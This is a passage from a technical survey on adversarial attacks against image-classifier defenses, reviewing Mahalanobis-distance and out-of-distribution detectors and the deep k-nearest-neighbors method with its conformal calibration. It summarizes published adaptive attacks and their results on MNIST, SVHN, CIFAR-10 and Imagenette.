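|---|---|---|---|---|
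| CIFAR-10 | LID | 78.69 | 84.39 | 57.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 97.95 | 99.50 | 66.85 |
| SVHN | LID | 57.70 | 58.92 | 61.11 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 73.17 | 74.67 | 64.72 |

The random flow serves as a control because it runs the same search through the same kind of network, but without training on clean images. The Mahalanobis detector caught its CIFAR-10 examples almost perfectly, so it was the training that helped the trained flow evade detection. The effect of training was much smaller on SVHN. There, LID did slightly better against the trained flow than against NATTACK, though it was close to chance against both.

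Disguising its examples made AdvFlow need more queries than NATTACK and succeed less often. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, it succeeded 99.42% of the time, nearly as often as NATTACK, but needed about 949 queries on average, compared with NATTACK's 238. On SVHN, its success rate was 90.31%, compared with 98.76% for NATTACK. The detector's AUROC of 67% against AdvFlow is still better than chance, whereas Joe and colleagues obtained AUROCs near zero by attacking the distance directly.

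### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Many systems also use the Mahalanobis distance to reject out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. An attacker who wants such an input accepted doesn't need a particular label, since none of the network's classes is right. The attacker therefore drops the classification loss from the objective and minimizes only the distance.

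*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) attacked a large vision transformer that accepted CIFAR-100 images and rejected CIFAR-10 images. The task is hard because the two datasets look alike and differ only in what the pictures show. People score an AUROC of about 96% on it, and the detector scored 97.98%. After 30 small FGSM steps on the Mahalanobis distance, which changed no pixel value by more than 1/255, the detector's AUROC fell to a worse-than-chance 41.33%.

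He also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This removes much of what the distances to different classes have in common. The table shows AUROC in percent before and after the attack.

| Images to reject | Resolution at which the attacker changes them | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 by 384 | 97.98 → 41.33 | 97.11 → 71.84 |
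| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32 | 97.98 → 93.11 | 97.11 → 90.13 |
| SVHN | 384 by 384 | 99.40 → 34.47 | 97.19 → 43.22 |

The second row makes the headline result less dramatic, because an attacker limited to the original pixels lowered the detector's score by only about five points. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel images, so the system enlarges CIFAR pictures first. Most of the drop came from letting the attacker alter the enlarged version, which has 144 times as many values. But the attack was simple and its budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one, so these scores are best read as upper limits on the detector's robustness.

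The relative distance helped a lot in the first row and much less on SVHN. In a separate test with the ordinary distance, averaging the scores of two networks raised the AUROC under attack from about 55% to 69%. Neither remedy came close to restoring the original performance. *HALO* (2025) later found that even an attack aimed at the softmax output, which the relative distance doesn't use, significantly reduced that detector's AUROC.

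The attack can also make the detector reject an ordinary image, as Fort showed by altering a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab. Someone who wants to disrupt a system can therefore use it to cause false alarms.

The Mahalanobis detector does no better on smaller networks. In five tests on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, *ATOM* (2020) found that an $L_\infty$ attack reduced its AUROC from 94–99.6% to 2–18%. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that the detector fails drastically against an attack with a very small budget. The paper argues that ordinary adversarial examples with small changes should count as in-distribution, because an altered photograph of a cat still comes from the same source as other cat photographs. Lee and colleagues had treated adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs as abnormal and used one score to detect both. If adversarial examples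 count as in-distribution, an out-of-distribution detector makes no mistake by accepting them, and detecting them is a separate task.

### A distance can also be too small

An AUROC of zero means that every adversarial image had a smaller Mahalanobis distance than every clean one. The untargeted attacks of Joe and colleagues gave adversarial images unusually small distances, so a detector that flagged such distances would have caught almost all of these images.

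This follows from the Gaussian model itself. Suppose the representations of a class follow a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. After rescaling each principal direction by its standard deviation, the squared distance from the mean is

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $u_i^2$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so $D^2$ has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 512 dimensions, that is 512 give or take 32. The density is highest at the class mean, but there is so little volume near it that clean data almost never fall there. A squared distance of 256 would be eight standard deviations below average.

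The usual detector rejects only large distances. In this example, its threshold is about 565 at a 5% false positive rate. A two-sided test with the same false positive rate would accept only distances between about 450 and 576, so its upper limit would be only slightly higher. Fort shows an attack that lowered an airplane image's score from about 2,800 to 600, where clean images most often scored around 1,000. That transformer's representation has 1,024 units, so under the Gaussian model 600 is more than nine standard deviations below the mean. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian and their distances spread more widely, so the accepted range would have to be wider in practice.

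A two-sided test catches an attacker who overshoots, but an attacker who knows about it can aim for the middle of the band. He replaces the penalty $\lambda D_t^2$ with

$$\lambda\,\big(D_t^2(x') - d\big)^2.$$

The gradient of the new penalty is the old gradient multiplied by $2\lambda(D_t^2 - d)$, so it is no harder to compute. Minimizing the penalty lowers the distance when the image is too far from the mean and raises it when the image is too close. The attacker may not need the new penalty, because an attack that drives the distance from far above the band to far below it passes through typical values. With small enough steps, the attacker can stop there if the network already assigns the wrong label.

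## Deep k-nearest neighbors: checking each layer against the training data

LID and Mahalanobis distance depend on how far a representation lies from clean data. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced a classifier, DkNN, that instead checks whether the training images closest to an input carry the label that the network gives it. At every layer, DkNN finds the input's nearest training images and counts the labels that disagree with each possible prediction.

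Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it a school bus. Its nearest neighbors in the early layers should still be pandas, because the pixels have changed only slightly. In the later layers they should shift to buses, because the network ends up predicting "bus". An unaltered panda should have panda neighbors in every layer.

Papernot and McDaniel argue that an altered input starts in the correct class by definition, so some layer must have moved it out. The picture does still show the correct class, but its nearest training images at the first layer may not belong to that class. On MNIST, pixel distances do match the classes well. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, got 95.74% accuracy from a vote among the nearest training digits, using only raw pixels. Pixel distances work much less well for photographs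 of animals and vehicles, and the 2018 detection tests used only digits and traffic signs.

### The algorithm

Before using DkNN, the defender trains the network as usual, runs the training set through it and stores every image's representation at every layer. The defender also sets aside a calibration set of clean, labeled images that the network did not train on. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 images for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

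For a new input $x$, the method does the following:

1. It runs $x$ through the network and keeps the representation at each layer.
2. At each layer $\ell$, it finds the $k$ training images whose representations point in the most similar direction (cosine similarity) and lists their labels, $\Omega_\ell(x)$. A parameter search led to $k = 75$.
3. For each class $j$, it counts the neighbors at all layers whose label is not $j$. This is the nonconformity of $x$ with that class:
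$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_\ell \big|\{i \in \Omega_\ell(x) : i \neq j\}\big|.$$
4. It computes the share of calibration images whose own count, taken for their true label, is at least as large. If $A$ is the list of calibration counts, this share is
$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$
5. It predicts the class with the largest $p_j$.

The neighbor search takes the most memory and computation. The first layer of the MNIST network outputs 12,544 numbers per image, so storing that layer for 60,000 training images takes about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An exact search would compare the new input with all 60,000 images. DkNN instead uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors usually share a bucket, and compares the input only with training images that share a bucket with it. This can miss a true neighbor, but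 a few misses barely change a count over 75 labels. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) raises doubts about both the speed and the accuracy of DkNN on large datasets, though it also cites a related system that searched more than a billion images with an approximate method.

### A panda among buses

Take a network with three layers and $k = 5$, and suppose the altered panda has these neighbors:

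| Layer | Pandas | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

Seven neighbors are not buses and eight are not pandas, so the disagreement counts are 7 for "bus" and 8 for "panda". Suppose the ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. All are below 7, so $p$ is 0 for both classes. A clean panda image with 14 panda neighbors and one bus has a count of 1 for "panda". Seven of the ten calibration images have a count of at least 1, so $p$ for "panda" is 0.7.

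DkNN reports two numbers with each prediction. Credibility is the largest $p_j$, which is 0 for the altered panda and 0.7 for the clean one. Confidence is one minus the second-largest $p_j$, and it equals 1 for both images.

Confidence and credibility are both older than DkNN. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) describe a handwritten 6 that their method classified as a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. The confidence was high only because every other digit fitted even worse. They interpret low credibility as a sign that the input may be unlike the training data, such as a letter given to a system trained on digits.

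The altered panda's two classes also tie at zero, so the prediction is undecided. Papernot and McDaniel report that ties are rare in practice. Large calibration sets probably help, since they usually include a few misclassified images with very high counts, so $p$ is seldom exactly zero.

The count doesn't record which layer each neighbor came from, which the panda story seems to rely on. With $L$ layers, the count for class $j$ is $Lk$ minus the number of neighbors labeled $j$, so choosing the largest $p_j$ amounts to a vote among all $Lk$ neighbors, regardless of layer order. An input with 5, 4 and 0 panda neighbors in successive layers gets the same count for "panda" as one with 3, 3 and 3, even though only the first input changes class along the way.

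The method also ignores how far away the neighbors are once it has found them. An input far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbors, and it gets full credibility if they all belong to one class at every layer. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) proposes a credibility score that depends on how close the input is to the training points of the predicted class, so the score falls when the input is far from all of them.

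### What the calibration guarantees

The share $p_j$ is a p-value from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that convert a score of how unusual a data point is into a probability statement. These methods assume that the data are exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the data points are reordered. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition.

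If a clean input is exchangeable with the calibration images, its count for its true label is equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration counts. The chance that it is among the highest 5% is therefore at most 5%. Credibility can't be lower than the true label's p-value, so a clean input has a credibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. A credibility threshold therefore also caps the false positive rate. The threshold that Yun and colleagues set from clean scores relies on the same result.

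Strictly, the formula for $p_j$ should count the new input along with the calibration images, which adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this correction, a p-value of zero can occur even for ordinary data. With 750 calibration images, the omission hardly matters, since it raises the cap for a threshold of 0.05 only to about 5.1%. With the ten images in the example, the correction would raise the altered panda's credibility from 0 to 1/11, or about 0.09.

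Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST. When they rejected every input with a credibility below 0.1, accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, which they considered very low for MNIST. This loss of just under eight percentage points is within the theoretical cap of ten.

About 55% of clean digits had a credibility between 0.9 and 1, and the average was 0.66. This could be because about 55% of clean digits have no disagreeing neighbors. Those digits get a credibility of 1, because every calibration count is at least zero. If the credibilities of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, the overall average is 0.65. If this explanation is right, a single disagreeing neighbor out of 300 would lower a digit's credibility from 1 to 0.45 or less.

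If there are few ties, the true label's p-value is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for clean inputs, however accurate the classifier is. Even with a nearly perfect classifier, many correct predictions would therefore have low credibility, so credibility is not the chance that a prediction is correct. Papernot and McDaniel partly judged it by that standard, treating it as ideal if predictions with a credibility near 0.3 were right about 30% of the time.

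The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that attacks are caught. According to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), the method gives valid results with any real-valued measure of strangeness. A defender could replace the disagreement count with a random number and keep the same cap on false positives, but that number would not help distinguish attacks from clean inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether disagreement among neighbors reveals adversarial examples.

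The assumption also fails for an attacker's inputs. The attacker chooses $x'$ for its effect on the network, so $x'$ is not another draw from the source of the calibration images, and its rank among them is no longer random. An attack that ignores the detector may happen to produce a high count, but an adaptive attacker can search for an input with a low one, and the theorem rules out neither outcome.

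Later work has studied a related failure in conformal prediction. A conformal prediction set lists every label whose p-value exceeds some $\varepsilon$, and for clean inputs it contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, show that this probability drops drastically under imperceptible adversarial changes. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) adds that it can fall arbitrarily far below $1-\varepsilon$ when the defender has calibrated on clean data.

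Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the defender can restore exchangeability by attacking the calibration images at the strength the attacker will use, but usually doesn't know that strength. In DkNN, this remedy would also make adversarial inputs harder to detect. Attacked calibration images would tend to have high counts, so comparing adversarial inputs with them would raise the inputs' credibility.

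Zargarbashi and colleagues instead add random noise to each input, which lets them guarantee coverage for every change up to a fixed size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and clean coverage is 95%, their formula guarantees average coverage above 87% for any $L_2$ change up to 0.25. This protects the prediction set's chance of including the true label, but doesn't help detect changed inputs.

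### The 2018 results

DkNN classified clean images about as accurately as the networks alone. It scored 99.1% on MNIST, 90.9% on SVHN and 93.6% on GTSRB, compared with 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% for the networks.

Papernot and McDaniel then made adversarial examples for each network and gave the same images to DkNN. These attacks were oblivious, but the researchers also tried one adaptive attack. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that were labeled correctly.

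| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 | 74.5 |

DkNN recovered most of the accuracy lost to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but still mislabeled more than 80% of BIM images on every dataset. Against BIM, the defense therefore depends on the wrong predictions having low enough credibility to be rejected.

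Papernot and McDaniel report that adversarial images usually had low credibility, but they show this in diagrams of accuracy against credibility and don't give detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. On GTSRB, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5. This is weak evidence, because a threshold of 0.5 could reject up to half of all clean images under the calibration guarantee. The softmax did worse, often giving wrong labels a probability above 0.9 on FGSM and BIM images.

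They also tested images from other sources, with no attacker involved. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters in the same format as MNIST digits.

| Network trained on | Unusual inputs | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 images | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

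Credibility and the top softmax probability are on different scales, so credibility's lower averages don't show that it is better at separating unusual inputs from clean ones. With ten classes, the top softmax probability can't fall below 10%, and on clean images it was almost always above 80%. Still, credibility was 6% for letters, far below the 66% average that Sitawarin and Wagner found for clean digits, so it did respond to unfamiliar inputs.

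Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one. They found MNIST and SVHN images whose official labels were wrong or ambiguous.

The neighbors can also help people understand a prediction. A ResNet trained on ImageNet labeled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and the ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball of similar color in the air. When the football was cropped out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbors were tennis players, so the ball had probably contributed to the original mistake.

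### Why BIM did better than the other attacks

FGSM and BIM had the same $L_\infty$ budget on each dataset: 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB. FGSM normally changes every pixel by the full budget, so BIM's success is unlikely to come from larger changes.

Part of the gap in the table arises because FGSM fooled the networks less often than BIM did. Assuming DkNN kept every label that the network got right, it corrected about 38% of the misclassified MNIST images for FGSM and 16% for BIM. On GTSRB it corrected 11% and 8%, so the two attacks were almost equally hard to undo there.

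Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM images contain some features of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks. This is plausible because BIM ran for a fixed number of steps here, so it continued after the label had flipped. On MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01, which add up to four times the perturbation budget. The later steps strengthen the evidence for a wrong class, and as that evidence builds up in earlier layers, the neighbors there also change class. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide farther away.

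The Carlini-Wagner attack, run here at its default confidence of zero, changes the input so little that the early layers' representations barely move, and their nearest neighbors still tend to have the true label. The MNIST network has four layers with 75 neighbors each, or 300 in total. If all the neighbors in the first three layers have the true label, the true class wins the vote by 225 to 75, even if every neighbor in the last layer belongs to the wrong class.

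The neighbor counts on GTSRB support this explanation. Fewer neighbors matched the network's wrong prediction for Carlini-Wagner images than matched its prediction for clean ones, and Papernot and McDaniel single out this attack as the clearest case. In the early layers, the neighbors of adversarial images also had a wider mix of labels than those of clean images, so these layers were often ambiguous rather than clearly indicating the true class.

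The 94.4% result is therefore specific to an attack that stops at the decision boundary, the same setting that had made LID look better than it was. The tests did not include high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, which have to change the image more, so more of their nearest neighbors in the early layers would probably come from the wrongly predicted class.

*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) found that DkNN's trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy grows sharply in deeper layers. This would make sense if deeper layers separate clean classes better but are also changed more by the attack. DkNN gives each layer the same 75 votes, so an attacker who wants a credible wrong label has to change the neighbors in the early layers too.

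## Attacks on deep k-nearest neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN against an attacker who knows the method and the whole training set. For each test image, the attacker picks a guide, the image from another class whose first-layer representation is closest to the test image's. The attacker then changes the test image, within an $L_\infty$ budget, to bring its first-layer representation as close to the guide's as possible. Later layers compute their outputs from the first, so if the match is close enough, the altered image should have the guide's neighbors at every layer. Sabour and colleagues had introduced this kind of matching in 2015.

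The attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images at a perturbation limit of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN images at a limit of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful attacks had also changed how people would classify the images. They showed a grid of these images, described each as either ambiguous or now depicting the wrong class, and questioned whether a small $L_\infty$ distance should define an adversarial example.

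### Did the pictures change their meaning?

If they did, DkNN was partly right to change its answer. The reply is plausible for some SVHN images. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can darken a digit and brighten its background by 0.1 each, which erases any digit with a contrast below 0.2. The reply is less convincing for MNIST, where a black background pixel can't rise above 0.3 and a white stroke can't fall below 0.7, so the original strokes stay much brighter than anything the attack adds. Papernot and McDaniel report no test with human participants.

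Even if all the successful images were ambiguous, this might only reflect how the attack works. First-layer representations stay close to the pixels, so an attack that has to copy one of them must change some of what the image shows. Fooling DkNN doesn't require copying a first-layer representation. DkNN adds up the votes from all its layers, so an attacker can lose every vote at the first layer and still cause it to assign the wrong label.

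Their other results also suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. Ordinary BIM, which does not take DkNN into account, fooled it on more than 80% of images from both datasets, with smaller budgets than the adaptive attack had. An attacker who knows the defense can also run BIM, so the low success rate of first-layer matching is weak evidence that DkNN is robust.

### Why DkNN gives an attacker no gradient

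A stronger attack would lower DkNN's disagreement count directly, but the count has no useful gradient because a training image votes only if it is among the $k$ nearest. If $k = 75$, the 75th neighbor is at distance 0.50 and an image of a bus is at 0.60, moving the input until the bus is at 0.51 adds no vote for "bus". The vote is added only once the bus is closer than the 75th neighbor.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how a $k$-nearest-neighbor classifier divides the input space into convex polyhedra. Each polyhedron contains all the inputs that share the same $k$ nearest training points. The classifier's output is constant within each polyhedron, so its gradient there is zero. For $n$ training points there are up to $\binom{n}{k}$ polyhedra, each with at most $k(n-k)$ faces. With 60,000 training images and $k = 75$, that is up to about $10^{249}$ polyhedra,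 with as many as 4.5 million faces each.

When $k = 1$, an attacker can find the smallest successful change exactly. Each training point has a region of inputs that are closer to it than to any other training point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that the attacker can compute the distance from the input to the region of every training point with a different label and take the smallest. At larger $k$ there are far too many regions to check. The method also requires the regions to have flat boundaries, and boundaries that are flat in a hidden layer are usually curved in pixel space, where the attacker works.

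### Votes on a sliding scale

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack replaces each yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of distance. It first chooses $m$ guide images $x_i$ from the training set and then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\ell(x_i)-f_\ell(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\ell\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha u}},$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$ and $f_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for guides from the wrong class and −1 for guides from the original class. The threshold $\eta_\ell$ stands in for the distance at which training images stop having a vote. Sitawarin and Wagner set it to the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th nearest neighbor.

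The sigmoid $\sigma$ is near 0 for guides well inside the threshold and near 1 for guides well outside it. At the attack's steepness of $\alpha = 4$, a guide exactly at the threshold pulls on the input with a strength of 1, a guide 0.5 beyond it with 0.42, and a guide 1 beyond it with 0.07. The attack therefore moves the input mostly toward guides that can soon gain a vote. An objective that summed the distances would keep pulling the input toward guides that already have a vote.

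In their experiments, Sitawarin and Wagner took all the guides from a single wrong class, the one whose average image was closest to the input. They used the 75 images of that class nearest to the input at the first layer, and kept the guides and thresholds fixed throughout the attack. They tested this attack and first-layer matching on their MNIST version of DkNN. The distances and credibility in the table are averages over successful examples.

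| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Mean $L_2$ change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.83% | 0 | 0.66 |
| First-layer matching | $L_\infty$ of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | $L_\infty$ of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First-layer matching | $L_2$ penalized | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | $L_2$ penalized | 0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| First-layer matching | $L_2$ of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
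| Sigmoid | $L_2$ of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The sigmoid attack did far better under every limit, and at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 it reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero. The $L_\infty$ examples weaken Papernot and McDaniel's reply, because the changes were spread over the whole image and did not noticeably alter its meaning. Some of the $L_2$ examples fit the reply better. In one, the attack turned a six into a five by thinning the line that distinguishes them, and in others it closed the tops of fours.

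An attack that changes the label can still fail, because DkNN can reject a prediction with low credibility. A credibility threshold of 0.1 rejected 72% of the adversarial examples at a perturbation budget of 0.2 and 57% at 0.3, but it also rejected enough clean digits to lower accuracy on them by nearly eight percentage points.

These examples were fairly easy to detect because most of their first-layer neighbors still belonged to the correct class, while nearly all their last-layer neighbors belonged to the wrong one. DkNN is designed to detect this pattern. But the attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, and with a larger $L_2$ budget (last row of the table), mean credibility reached 0.38, far above the 0.05 threshold that would limit false alarms to about 5%.

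### The 2020 attack and its smaller changes

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, set out to find the smallest $L_2$ change that alters the label. Their new attack minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big\{w_i\big(\|f_\ell(x_i)-f_\ell(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta_\ell^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\big\} + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

A guide from the wrong class stops contributing to the first sum once it is inside the threshold by a small margin $\Delta$. The second term keeps the change to the input small. Half the guides now come from the correct class, so the attack also pushes those images out of the neighbor set.

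The attack also recomputes the thresholds and guides every few steps. Gradient attacks on LID had failed because their calculation left out images that became neighbors during the attack, and recomputing addresses this. The attack runs several times, sometimes starting from a nearby training image of another class. Such a starting point is already misclassified, so the search can move back toward the original image instead of getting stuck before it finds any adversarial example.

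For plain nearest-neighbor classification, the exact method finds the smallest successful change, which gives a baseline for the 2020 attack. In a test on threes and fives with 2,000 training digits and $k = 1$, the exact method took about 30 hours and found that the smallest successful change averaged 2.48. The 2020 attack took five minutes and found changes averaging 2.75, 11% above the optimum, while the 2019 attack's changes were 39% above it. At $k = 5$, an approximate version of the exact method took 44 hours and found larger changes than the 2020 attack.

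Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked several defenses on the full MNIST dataset, using 100 correctly classified test digits for each. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two networks without a neighbor search.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Mean $L_2$ change, 2019 attack | Mean $L_2$ change, 2020 attack or Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 98.78% | not applicable | 1.40 |
| Nearest neighbors in pixel space | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
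| Nearest neighbors at one hidden layer | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| DkNN, four layers | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 96.47% | not applicable | 2.83 |
| DkNN on the adversarially trained network | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

The 2020 attack succeeded on every digit. It used changes 12% smaller than the 2019 attack did against DkNN and 28% smaller against the one-layer version. The one-layer version would have ranked above DkNN if both had been tested only with the 2019 attack, so testing with a weak attack can even put defenses in the wrong order.

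DkNN increased the change an attacker needs by 26%, from 1.40 to 1.75, while adversarial training doubled it. Adding DkNN to the adversarially trained network seems to have made that network easier to fool, although the comparison involves two different attacks and neither is guaranteed to find the smallest change.

These figures ignore credibility, which was very low for the 2020 examples. Sitawarin and Wagner also ran a version of the attack that kept an altered digit only if nearly all its neighbors came from the wrong class. When at least 98% of neighbors had to come from that class, credibility was at least 0.275 and the mean change was 3.39. When all of them had to, credibility was 1 and the mean change was 4.03. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for $L_2$ attacks on MNIST, because changes this large are clearly visible and contain recognizable parts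 of the wrong digit.

This is the best result for DkNN under an adaptive attack, since 3.39 exceeds even the 2.83 for adversarial training. But the defender gets it only by requiring a credibility of 0.275, which can reject more than a quarter of clean digits. The attack also kept the same objective and changed only its rule for which digits to keep, and Sitawarin and Wagner accept that a better attack might overturn the conclusion.

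### Training a network to imitate the neighbor search

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, had already reported examples that were harder to filter. They trained a small network to predict the neighbors' votes instead of writing down a smooth formula for them. The network is a single fully connected layer that takes a hidden representation and outputs the share of the $k$ nearest neighbors in each class. The attacker runs FGSM or BIM on this imitation, which has ordinary gradients, and gives the result to the real DkNN.

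An imitation trained only on the winning label would behave much like the network's own classifier, so attacking it would add little. Li and colleagues therefore also penalized the difference between the true vote shares $p$ and the predicted ones $q$, measured by $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. They tested the attack on MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, using the attack settings from the original DkNN paper. The table gives accuracy under BIM.

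| Dataset | DkNN, ordinary BIM | DkNN, BIM on the imitation | One-layer nearest neighbors, BIM on the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.80% | 5.97% | 1.03% |
| SVHN | 17.90% | 10.23% | 9.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.28% | 12.88% | 7.54% |

The imitation improved the attack on all three datasets, but only modestly, because BIM alone already achieved most of the effect. The method had a larger effect on credibility. On MNIST, its adversarial examples had a mean credibility of 0.46 and a mean $L_2$ change of 3.0, compared with 0.10 and 3.48 for the 2019 sigmoid attack under its $L_\infty$ limit. In one test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 48% of clean images.

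An average credibility of 0.46 at 3.0 makes it less likely that the 3.39 from the 2020 paper is a true minimum. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2020 attack required every example to reach 0.275, while an average of 0.46 can include many examples with low credibility.

Li and colleagues also report cutting DkNN's accuracy to 5.71% with a mean $L_2$ change of only 1.49. This is surprisingly small for an $L_\infty$ attack, since the dedicated $L_2$ attack needed 1.75. Differences between the networks might explain it, but the accuracy figures in the table are safer evidence.

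### ASK: a soft neighbor loss for attack and training

MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST are easy datasets on which simple classifiers do well. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose images they shrank to 128 by 128 pixels.

The attack takes the $K$ training images of each class nearest to the original input at layer $\ell$. For each class $c$ it computes the average cosine similarity $\bar a_c$ between those images and the altered input, and then treats these averages like logits:

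$$L_\ell(x') = -\log \frac{\exp(\bar a_y/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\bar a_c/\tau)},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This is the usual classification loss with similarities in place of the network's own scores. PGD can maximize it, or a weighted sum of it over several layers, within a fixed budget. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. At 0.03, the value they used for the layers they tested most, a lead of 0.05 in average similarity makes one class about five times as likely as another.

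Wang and colleagues applied DkNN with $K = 5$ to one or two of the five convolutional blocks in adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy under attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Blocks DkNN checks | ASK | AdvKNN | Sigmoid attack (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Third | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fourth | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Third and fourth | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
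| Imagenette | Third | 34.4% | 58.8% | 51.4% |
| Imagenette | Fourth | 26.7% | 44.9% | 56.5% |
| Imagenette | Third and fourth | 34.5% | 50.5% | 58.4% |

Accuracy under ASK was at least 13 points lower than under the older attacks in every row. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sigmoid attack, which ran for 20 steps instead of its original 400, and Wang and colleagues did not include the improved version from 2020. Still, an evaluation using only the older attacks would have greatly overstated DkNN's robustness.

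The attacker doesn't need to know which layers DkNN checks. When DkNN used the fourth block, attacking only the third left accuracy at 55.2%, but attacking both left it at 37.1%, almost as low as attacking the fourth alone. The images that survived were mostly well inside their own class, and about 87% of them had 50 nearest neighbors that all belonged to the correct class, compared with 23% of the images on which the attack succeeded.

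Wang and colleagues also use the ASK loss to train the network. Their version of adversarial training generates one set of examples that maximizes the usual classification error and another that maximizes the ASK loss, then trains the network to resist both. Applied at the fourth block, it raised DkNN's accuracy under the ASK attack on CIFAR-10 from 36.7% to 43.6% when DkNN used that block alone, and from 41.0% to 45.9% when it used both blocks. On Imagenette, the gains were 3.9 and 1.3 percentage points.

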